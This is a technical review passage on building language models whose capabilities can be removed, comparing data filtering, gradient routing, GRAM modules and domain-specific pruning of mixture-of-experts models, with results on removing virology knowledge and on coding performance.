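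In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, aiming to keep them from learning information that could help with biological weapons. Their filter first searched every document for suspicious terms such as "pathogen" and passed any document with fewer than two. This step took very little compute and cleared about 92% of the documents. The stricter version dropped all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute that training did.

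The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous biology and did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They also resisted relearning far better than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it, so the protection is incomplete. The same property would be convenient in a coding assistant, because a user who needs to scale a recipe could paste it in.

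This makes data filtering the natural standard for judging any method that removes parts of a model. Deleting a recipe module works as intended if the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on recipes.

Filtering has two practical weaknesses. The first is that it depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that a classifier from O'Brien and colleagues' work caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The second is that each set of capabilities needs its own training run, so a developer who wants to offer four optional subjects in every combination has to train 16 models. Filtering doesn't make the models smaller, either. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had the same 6.9 billion parameters as the unfiltered one and trained on the same number of tokens.

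### One expert for each domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to get several models out of one training run. DEMix replaced each feed-forward block with eight blocks of the same size, called experts, and was tested with one expert for each of eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. A court opinion passed only through the legal experts, and it updated only those experts and the attention layers and word embeddings that all the domains shared.

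To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues switched off one domain's experts and measured perplexity on that domain's text. A perplexity of 20 means the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options, so lower is better. In their smallest model, average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5 when a domain lost its expert. Models retrained without the domain scored 30.6, so removing the expert came fairly close to leaving the domain out of training. They warn that removal doesn't guarantee the model forgets the domain, because the shared layers had still learned from all eight domains.

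DEMix also saves memory, because a developer who needs only one domain can delete seven of the eight experts in every layer. The table compares the resulting model with a dense model of the same size trained on equal amounts of text from every domain. Each figure is an average over the eight domains.

| Parameters with all experts | Parameters with one expert | Perplexity with the matching expert | Perplexity of a dense model of that smaller size |
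|---|---|---|---|
| 512 million | 125 million | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 350 million | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| 3.8 billion | 760 million | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| 7.0 billion | 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 13.6 |

The specialised model has a clear lead at the smallest size but none at the largest. The comparison also omits an even stronger baseline, a dense model trained on a single domain for the whole training budget. That model would see eight times as much of the domain's text as a DEMix expert did, and would probably predict that text better.

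The design also assumes that every expert can train on the same amount of data, but removable subjects are usually much rarer than general text. If virology makes up 0.25% of the training data, its expert has to learn everything a feed-forward block normally contributes, including basic grammar, from that small share, because no general expert is active alongside it.

### Choosing which weights a text may change

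Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, lets general and specialised parts work on the same text while controlling which of them learns from it. Take a layer with a large core and a small virology module, whose outputs are added together:

output = core(h) + virology(h)

Training normally changes every weight w in proportion to its gradient. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which depends on the kind of text:

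w ← w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the step size. On a batch of virology papers, the mask is 1 for the module and 0 for the core, so only the module learns. On a batch of general text, the developer can reverse the mask so that only the core learns.

Suppose each part has a single weight, the input is 1, and the right output for a virology text is 1. The core's weight is 0.5 and the module's is 0.1, so the layer outputs 0.6. With squared error as the loss, both gradients are 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. With a step size of 0.25, the update adds 0.2 to each weight that is allowed to change.

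| | Core | Module | Output | Output without the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After an ordinary update | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| After a routed update | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The ordinary update reaches the right answer at once, but part of the improvement is in the core and stays there when the developer deletes the module. Routed updates take more steps, but deleting the module then removes the whole improvement.

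Cloud and colleagues tried a version of this on a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the forest stories had no label, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at predicting other stories. DEMix failed this test because, unless every forest story had a label, removing its forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. This happened because the general expert had learned from far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

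In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A few steps of training on web text repaired most of the general damage, but the model remained noticeably worse at virology even after a little retraining on virology texts. The effect was almost as strong when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement.

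Removing the extra neurons probably caused general damage because the rest of the network had come to rely on them. Gradient routing changes what the network learns but not its forward pass, so these neurons were active on ordinary text throughout training.

### Switching the module off for general text

Shilov and colleagues address this problem with selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for the unwanted subject. When a text has a reliable "general" label, they set the reserved weights to zero while the model processes it, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

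Shilov and colleagues also apply the masks at a different place, calculating all the gradients as usual and then discarding the ones for the shared weights. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons or layers. Because gradients travel backwards through a network, this also reduces the information that reaches earlier layers, and it doesn't stop the text from changing the weights applied to those outputs.

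In their first experiment, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled and trained on them in the ordinary way. Whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled, the method removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did. When 1% was unlabelled, it came close to a perfect filter on Spanish, but the model's English was only as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

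To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the shared weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models for comparison on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. In one case, the masked model had been trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted its reserved weights, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. When a filter misses the same stories, they have their full effect on the model. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

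Their second experiment is closer to the problem a developer would face, because the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. A mild filter dropped only biology articles, while a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, many of which contain some biology. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the masked model performed between the two filtered models, so it had kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter discarded.

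Masking reduced the model's general ability, so it needed about 5–6% more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same loss on subjects other than biology. Both filtered models did better than the ordinary one on those subjects because none of their training was on biology.

### GRAM

The most complete test of removable modules so far comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, gives every feed-forward layer a large core and one small module for each optional subject. The layer's output is

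h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. After training, the developer chooses a set of subjects by setting the other values.

A virology text always updates the virology module. It also updates the core and the other shared weights with a probability that Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. In their main experiment this probability was 0.5, so half of the virology batches could also improve the general parts of the model. General text always updates the core, and in one batch out of five a randomly chosen module is switched on and updated too. The table compares this with the earlier methods.

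| Kind of text | Cloud and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled virology | Mainly the added neurons | Only the reserved weights | The virology module, and sometimes the core |
| Labelled general text | All weights | Only the shared weights | The core, and sometimes one random module |
| Unlabelled text | All weights | All weights | All weights |

Keeping virology strictly out of the core can weaken the model on other topics. In small story models, Roland and colleagues varied the auxiliary spread from 0 (strict separation) to 1. At 0, removal worked best, but the model was weaker on everything it was meant to keep. At 1, the model was strongest on the retained topics, but removing a module took away much less.

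To put such results on one scale, they use a compute ratio. They record how the loss of an ordinary model falls during training and fit a curve to it:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted separately for each subject. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the ordinary model takes to reach a given loss. The compute ratio is this number for the tested model's loss, divided by the number for the ordinary model's final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the tested model's loss at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and low for those the developer removes.

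### From children's stories to virology

The first experiment used two million children's stories with 48 labelled topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had its own module in a model with 26 million parameters. Filtering required five separate models, one for general stories alone and one for each added topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
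|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM is nearly as good as filtering in every column. DEMix's figure for removed topics is low because the model is bad at all stories. Each of its experts had to learn to write from its own share of the data, which was small for the four special topics.

A story about aliens consists mostly of the same language as any other story, so the removal may be better than the 0.77 suggests. Roland and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module was off, the story still made sense, but it had tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

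The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and each had only 40 million tokens. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core's data so that knowledge of how papers are formatted wouldn't be credited to the virology module. GRAM again came close to filtering on all three measures, using a fifth of the training compute.

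Removal also mainly affected words specific to the topic. In a sentence about nuclear fission, deleting the module made "fission" and "scission" much harder to predict but hardly affected predictions of the ordinary words around them. Shilov and colleagues had found a broader loss of ability across biology texts. Both patterns are better evidence that a capability was removed than a high average error caused by a few extreme errors.

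A simpler method did as well as GRAM in this experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general data alone, froze it, and then trained a small LoRA adapter for each subject. These results give developers little reason to prefer GRAM if they have accurate labels and need only one optional subject at a time.

### Several modules at once

GRAM and adapters perform differently when more than one module or adapter is active. With only the virology module or adapter switched on, both methods did well on virology. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four, GRAM did about as well as before, even though it had never trained with all four modules active on the same text. The model with four adapters became worse on every kind of text.

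Four modules that work in any combination provide 16 different models, which is encouraging for building models from chosen parts. The result is better than what Gurgurov and colleagues got from separately trained steering gates, which interfered with one another when combined. But GRAM trains all its modules around the same core in the same run, so the result is little evidence that parts from different runs would work together. Roland and colleagues also tested each subject on its own texts. Their test shows that the modules don't interfere with one another, but not that virology and cybersecurity modules can solve a problem together.

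They say they have no clear explanation for the difference. One likely contributor is switching on random modules during general text. When they left this out of the story models, the core scored 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. With moderate use, both scores were about 0.93. When a module was active on every general batch, the core scored only 0.79 with all modules off. The core seems to work well both with and without a module only if it has trained under both conditions.

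In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues found that results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module. This held both when they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and when they trained small feed-forward modules on top of a frozen model.

### When half the labels are missing

Labelling trillions of words by subject is expensive and error-prone, so Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half the training data, using a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method treated all unlabelled text as general. GRAM instead switched on the core and every module for unlabelled text and updated them all.

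With all four subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods (lower is better). Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99. The filtered model had learned a good deal of virology from texts the filter missed, and nobody could delete that knowledge afterwards because it was spread through the whole network.

Roland and colleagues had to redesign GRAM to get this result, cutting each module from 10% of an ordinary layer's width to 1.25% and the core to 95%. A developer with badly labelled data might therefore need several trial runs to find a good size, which would reduce the saving over filtering.

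### Why unlabelled text ends up in the right module

Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Training on labelled virology texts first creates useful features in the virology module. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology text, the module is active and already predicts much of the text correctly. The remaining error is small, so training puts little pressure on the core to learn the same thing.

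In the layer with two weights, the module's weight approaches 0.5 after enough routed updates, and the layer's output approaches 1. An unlabelled virology text then produces almost no error, so the core's weight stays near 0.5 even though the text can update it. A filtered model has no module, so its core produces only 0.5, and the large error on the unlabelled text pushes the core's weight towards 1.

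This also explains why DEMix doesn't benefit. Only one of its experts is active on a given text, so a virology expert can't reduce the general expert's errors on an unlabelled paper.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed one token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Raising the value in that dimension made the model write about California.

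Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by measuring the gradients that unmasked texts produced in their bilingual model. Spanish texts caused much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English texts did, but the two languages caused changes of similar size in the shared weights. If only size mattered, more Spanish should have leaked into the shared weights than the leakage test found, so Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters too. Absorption is therefore plausible and has some support, but Roland and colleagues say it still needs direct investigation in GRAM.

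### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion, and kept only virology and the general core. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased, while performance on the retained subjects did not.

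Small models may learn little about any subject beyond general language, which the core provides anyway. Larger models learn more facts and methods specific to virology or nuclear physics, so their performance in those subjects drops more without the specialised data. If so, experiments on small models understate how much a removable module can hold.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on the retained subject, virology, than the trend would suggest, probably because the training procedure changed. To save memory, the training program adds up gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. In the smaller GRAM models, each group of batches contained either general or specialised text. In the largest, a group could contain both, and the program kept each module's gradients separate.

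The change helps GRAM's modules a great deal. In a test at 200 million parameters, it raised the compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. In the smaller models, Roland and colleagues had compensated for the weaker procedure by showing specialised texts three or four times as often, and they kept doing so at 5 billion parameters. They believe the correct figure would be close to filtering's.

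Another reason the evidence is weakest at the largest sizes is that Roland and colleagues ran the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. They trained the largest on about 100 billion tokens, whereas Mistral used one to three trillion for its small models.

### What removal can't separate

All these methods require the developer to say where one subject ends and another begins. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted skills overlap this much. Cloud and colleagues found overlap in a simpler case, where a network that had learned to compress and rebuild images of only five of the ten handwritten digits could also rebuild the other five with little error. Leaving those five digits out of the network's training data would not have removed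 that ability.

This hardly matters for the coding assistant, because the developer wants to keep skills that recipes share with installation guides, such as following numbered steps. But for a dangerous subject, the part it shares with other subjects may matter most.

Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A developer would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, and this training could teach the core to do things that had required a module. Salim and colleagues found that instruction following was the first ability to fail in a pruned model, so the effect of removing a module on that ability is also worth testing.

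Most of the evidence is also about loss, which usually tracks performance on real tasks. But the ratio of 0.60 doesn't show whether the model could still answer a practical question about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues did use question-answering tests, but they found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on one popular set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where random guessing would score 25%.

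The evidence on relearning is more reassuring. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. both found that the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as in models trained on filtered data, and much harder than when unlearning methods were applied after training.

### Control with little saving

With GRAM, a developer can steer a model by scaling the output of a known, removable module, as well as by switching the module on or off. In the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised this number, the model's ability in the module's subject rose smoothly, and its ability on general text stayed the same.

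Modules can also hold behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid with wanted and unwanted goal squares, and routed the behaviour of seeking each kind to its own expert. The training program could only sometimes check which kind of square the agent had reached. With checks on 5% of the squares, the expert for the wanted square did as well as the other methods with six times as many checks. However, the environment was very simple, and the approach requires the agent to still behave sensibly after one expert is removed.

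Deleting modules shrinks the model only slightly. Each of GRAM's four modules has 49.2 million parameters, and together they add about 197 million to an 800-million-parameter model. Deleting one reduces the total by about 5%. Deleting all four leaves a core the same size as an ordinary model, with the same memory and computation requirements. In the Wikipedia experiment, the reserved weights made up only about 2% of each layer.

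The core is large because everything without its own label goes there. A recipe module would let the developer of a coding assistant delete recipes, but Roman history and thousands of other subjects would stay in the core unless each had its own label and module. Developers must also choose the modules before training, so the method doesn't help someone who has only a finished model.

A developer could instead use a much smaller core and put most of the weights in large modules. This would make GRAM more like DEMix, whose experts hold most of the model, so deleting them saves a lot of memory. It would also bring back DEMix's difficulty with rare subjects, because a large module needs plenty of training data. A large module might therefore work better for code, which has plenty of data, than for virology. Roland and colleagues never made the core narrower than nine-tenths of an ordinary layer's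 width, so their experiments don't show how small it could be before the modules had to learn basic language themselves.

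## Keeping only the experts a domain needs

GRAM's removable modules make up only a small part of the model, so deleting them saves little. Many of the largest open models use a mixture of experts, which already keeps most of its weights in separate feed-forward blocks called experts. If each expert served one domain, the developer of a coding assistant could keep the coding experts and delete the rest, without labelling any training data.

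### How the router chooses

In each layer, the router is a table of weights P that turns a token's activations h into one score per expert:

g = Ph

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It weights their outputs by the exponentials of those scores, scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. The activations are h = (1, 2), and the router's rows for experts A to D are (1, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (1, −1). The scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the layer runs A and B and skips C and D. The weights for A and B are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 A(h) + 0.27 B(h).

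The saving in computation can be very large. Kimi-K2, the largest of the open models listed in *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), has 1,026 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. In each layer, it runs eight of its 384 routed experts, plus one shared expert that runs for every token.

All the experts still take up memory, because the next token may need different ones. If a layer chose eight of 128 experts at random for each token, a text of 100 tokens would leave only 0.2 experts unused on average. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per weight. The team ran it on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

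Deleting experts reduces this memory but not the computation per token, because the router still picks the same number from those that remain. It can still raise speed. With half its experts, DeepSeek-R1 fits on one server, which avoids sending data between two. Dong and colleagues report 2.99 times the original's throughput on the same hardware, with two copies of the smaller model running side by side. One copy is about 1.5 times as fast as the original.

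### What experts specialise in

Experts in standard models rarely specialize by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the developers of Mixtral, an early open model with eight experts per layer, found that it routed text from different sources, such as scientific papers and code, in similar ways. They concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

In *EMO*, Ryan Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found much the same in a newer model with 128 experts per layer. They grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by the experts the router preferred for them. The groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". In an example from Ai2's announcement of *EMO* (2026), the tokens of a health article were scattered across many groups. The most common group was one for possessives and definite articles, which the health article shared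 with every other text that uses "the" or "your". A developer who kept only the experts for health would lose the ones that handle "the".

Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation based on the router's simplicity. Since the router only multiplies the activations by fixed weights, two tokens with similar activations must get similar scores:

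‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any difference between activations. They prove a tighter version and confirm the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, because tokens with very different activations can still go to the same experts. On this view, experts divide up the space of activations, and their division matches human subjects only where the activations happen to be grouped by subject.

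One of their experiments used solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 models. They ran the solutions through three mixtures of experts and compared which experts each solution used most. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. The style of the solution apparently affected routing at least as much as the mathematics did.

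They also found that the experts a model uses to read a prompt are not a reliable guide to the ones it uses to write the answer. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they kept only the 12 experts out of 32 that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. This hardly affected how well the model predicted prompts on several topics, but its predictions got substantially worse once the text included answers. A developer who tests a pruned model only on prompts could therefore delete experts that it needs to write answers.

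This argument doesn't rule out experts for particular domains. Xi Wang and colleagues themselves found that mathematical and general web texts tended to use different experts, because their activations differed. Dong and colleagues provide causal evidence from DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. They ranked the experts separately on mathematics, science and coding problems, then removed those in the top 128 for coding but not for mathematics or science. The coding score fell from 63.3% to 55.7%, while the mathematics and science scores rose slightly. The removed experts mattered more for coding, but the model kept most of its coding ability without them.

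*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applies a stricter test to a model that runs eight of 128 experts per token. It groups experts by routing and records a prediction of what each group does before removing it. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effect of removing the same number of random experts. Most of the apparent specialisation disappeared under this test, and how often the router used a group did not predict the group's importance or how selective the damage from removing it was.

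### Cutting experts from finished models

Dong and colleagues' method, EASY-EP, starts with 25 examples from the wanted domain and the full model's answers to them. For every token t, it gives each active expert i the score

gᵢₜ × ‖eᵢₜ‖ × (1 − sₜ)

where gᵢₜ is the router's weight for the expert, ‖eᵢₜ‖ is the length of the expert's output, and sₜ measures how similar the token's activations are before and after the experts act. An expert with a weight of 0.5 may matter less than one with a weight of 0.3, if its output is much shorter. The last factor gives more importance to tokens that the experts change a lot. EASY-EP adds up the scores over all tokens and keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer.

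When Dong and colleagues kept a selected half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, the model averaged 66.6% on eight tests, compared with 67.2% for the full model. Keeping a random half gave 17.4%. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, random pruning did about as well as targeted pruning, but only after recovery training, which Dong and colleagues did not use.

The losses outside the chosen domain were large. In each pruned version below, half the experts remain.

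| Examples used to choose experts | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

The coding version lost more than half its score both in medicine and in operating a computer through commands. Its developer might not mind the loss in medicine, but operating a computer is much closer to what a coding assistant does. Choosing experts for several domains at once preserved more abilities, and the resulting model averaged 61.5% across the eight tests.

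Lasby and colleagues tested a similar method, REAP, on models with about 20 billion to one trillion parameters. REAP also multiplies the router's weight by the length of the expert's output, but averages the result only over the tokens for which that expert runs. It can therefore keep an expert that is rarely used but important when it is. The table shows the percentage results for the two largest models without further training.

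| Model | Experts removed | Writing code | Fixing real software faults | Using tools over several turns | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| | 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| | 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 37.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| | 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| | 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |

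Both models could still write code with half their experts removed, but Kimi-K2 lost more than half its ability to use tools over several turns. The results also depended on how the experts to remove were chosen. When Lasby and colleagues removed the half of Qwen3-Coder's experts that the router used least often, its coding score fell to 1%.

The examples used to score experts also had a large effect. In smaller models, using general web text instead of code to choose experts made coding scores collapse, in some cases to zero. Dong and colleagues saw the same with DeepSeek-R1, whose mathematics and coding scores both fell to zero. Experts must therefore differ by domain to some extent, although web text also differs from coding problems in format.

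Merging similar experts hurt text and code generation more than deleting experts did. Lasby and colleagues attribute this to the router, which can mix two separate experts in different proportions for each token, while merging fixes those proportions. With half the experts gone, Qwen3-30B scored 54.1% on code after pruning and at most 39.7% after merging, compared with 55.8% for the full model.

He, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *TENP*, instead trim neurons inside the less important experts. This also saves computation, because the experts that run are smaller. A DeepSeek model using about 64% of its usual active expert parameters lost only one point of accuracy. It did 10% better than the full model at generating code, so the score probably reflects more than how much of its original ability the model kept.

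### Training experts to work in groups

EMO is a mixture of experts that Ryan Wang and colleagues trained so that a small group of experts could work without the rest. DEMix and GRAM use labels to do this, but EMO uses only the boundaries between documents. During training, all the tokens in a document have to share a limited pool of experts, because most documents are about one subject.

The router first calculates its usual probabilities for each token t, written pₜ. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average probability over the whole document. Within the pool, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

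p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), where the sum runs over the experts j in D

Experts outside the pool get zero. Each token then uses its top k experts from the pool.

For example, take a short piece of code with four experts available, a pool of two and one active expert per token.

| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `the` (in a comment) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
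| `return` | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The pool is A and B. In a standard model, "the" would go to D, which might handle that word in every kind of text. Here it has to go to B, so B learns to handle "the" in code. Over many documents, each group should come to include what its subject needs, even ordinary grammar. Several groups therefore probably learn the same things, which uses up some of the model's capacity.

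The pool conflicts with load balancing, a standard part of training that keeps the router from sending everything to a few experts. It adds a penalty proportional to

n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. With four experts and one active per token, the penalty is 1 if all are used equally and 4 if one does everything. Training programs usually calculate it over a few documents at a time. A single code document that uses only A and B, half the time each, gets a penalty of 2, although this is exactly what EMO should learn.

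Ryan Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the shares over many documents across all the machines used in training. If a recipe elsewhere uses only C and D, all four experts have a share of one quarter, and the penalty for both documents is 1. Each document can then use only its own experts, as long as the documents together use every expert. Training was unstable without this change.

They also choose the pool size d at random for each document, from eight experts up to all of them. In an earlier test with the pool fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam with 32 experts, but only 29.6% with eight and 33.6% with all 128. Random pool sizes raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts, 33.7% with eight and 38.1% with all 128.

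### How small the groups can be

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active for each token. It has 128 experts per layer, including one that is always on, and runs eight at a time. Ryan Wang and colleagues trained it on one trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. For comparison, they trained a standard mixture of experts with the same design on the same data.

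To extract a group, they ran examples from one subject through the model, ranked the experts by average routing probability, and kept only the top-ranked ones. One prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to choose a good group. Across subjects, EMO lost about one percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and about three when it kept 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points at the same sizes.

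By these rounded sizes, EMO would shrink from 14 billion parameters to about 3.6 billion if it kept a quarter of its experts, and to about 1.9 billion if it kept an eighth. At two bytes per weight, its memory use would fall from 28 gigabytes to about 7 and 4 gigabytes, respectively. Each token would still use about one billion parameters.

A three-point loss matters more than it sounds, because the full model is weak. EMO scores 42.8% on MMLU with all its experts and 39.9% with 16. Guessing gives 25%, so keeping only 16 experts removes about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. A 15-point loss would leave the standard model barely better than guessing.

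The difference is clearer in the models' written answers. In one school mathematics problem, Tom gets four car washes a month at $15 each, and the task is to work out what he pays in a year. With 32 experts, EMO gave the correct answer, $720, while the standard model stopped at $60, the cost for one month. With eight experts, EMO also stopped at $60, and the standard model produced only strings of numbers and symbols.

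EMO's experts also group tokens by subject, such as health, news reporting or US politics. For most pairs of the 24 labelled kinds of web page, similarity in expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. The early layers of both models showed little division by subject.

A model may not need this training from the beginning. Ryan Wang and colleagues took the standard model after one trillion tokens and used document pools only for the final 50 billion. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. Its score is much closer to EMO's than to the standard model's, so most of the benefit came from the last 5% of training.

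### Compared with a small model

In versions trained on 130 billion tokens, Ryan Wang and colleagues compared groups of EMO's experts with two models that used equal memory from the start: a mixture of 32 experts and a dense model the size of eight experts. EMO's groups matched or beat both on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, EMO's eight-expert group scored nearly twice as high as the dense model.

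This is some of the best evidence that part of a large model can beat an ordinary small one. However, the comparison gives EMO a different group of experts for each subject, while each small model has to cover every subject. The small models scored higher on MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, which needs general knowledge. Ryan Wang and colleagues left that category out of their averages because it isn't a specific domain. A developer who needs only one domain could also distil a small model for it or train one mainly on its data. Wang and colleagues didn't test either option. They also didn't test writing code, so EMO's value for a coding assistant is unknown.

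They also say that the full model matches the standard one. Their own results show a small but fairly consistent loss:

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion | Standard, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five generative tasks | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
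| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO is behind on four of the five measures at both training lengths. After training on one trillion tokens, it solves about a seventh fewer school mathematics problems. These losses may be acceptable for a model that can be divided.

### Why some standard models survive pruning

EASY-EP and REAP succeeded on models not trained to be divided, while EMO's standard counterpart was damaged, and much of the difference comes from how many experts were removed. REAP's best results are for removing a quarter or half of the experts, while EMO's main tests remove three-quarters or seven-eighths. When Dong and colleagues used EASY-EP to remove three-quarters of DeepSeek-R1's experts, its average score fell from 67.2% to 45.2%, and its coding score from 63.3% to 42.5%. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts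 Models* (2026) found that Mixtral's MMLU-Pro score fell almost linearly as more experts were removed.

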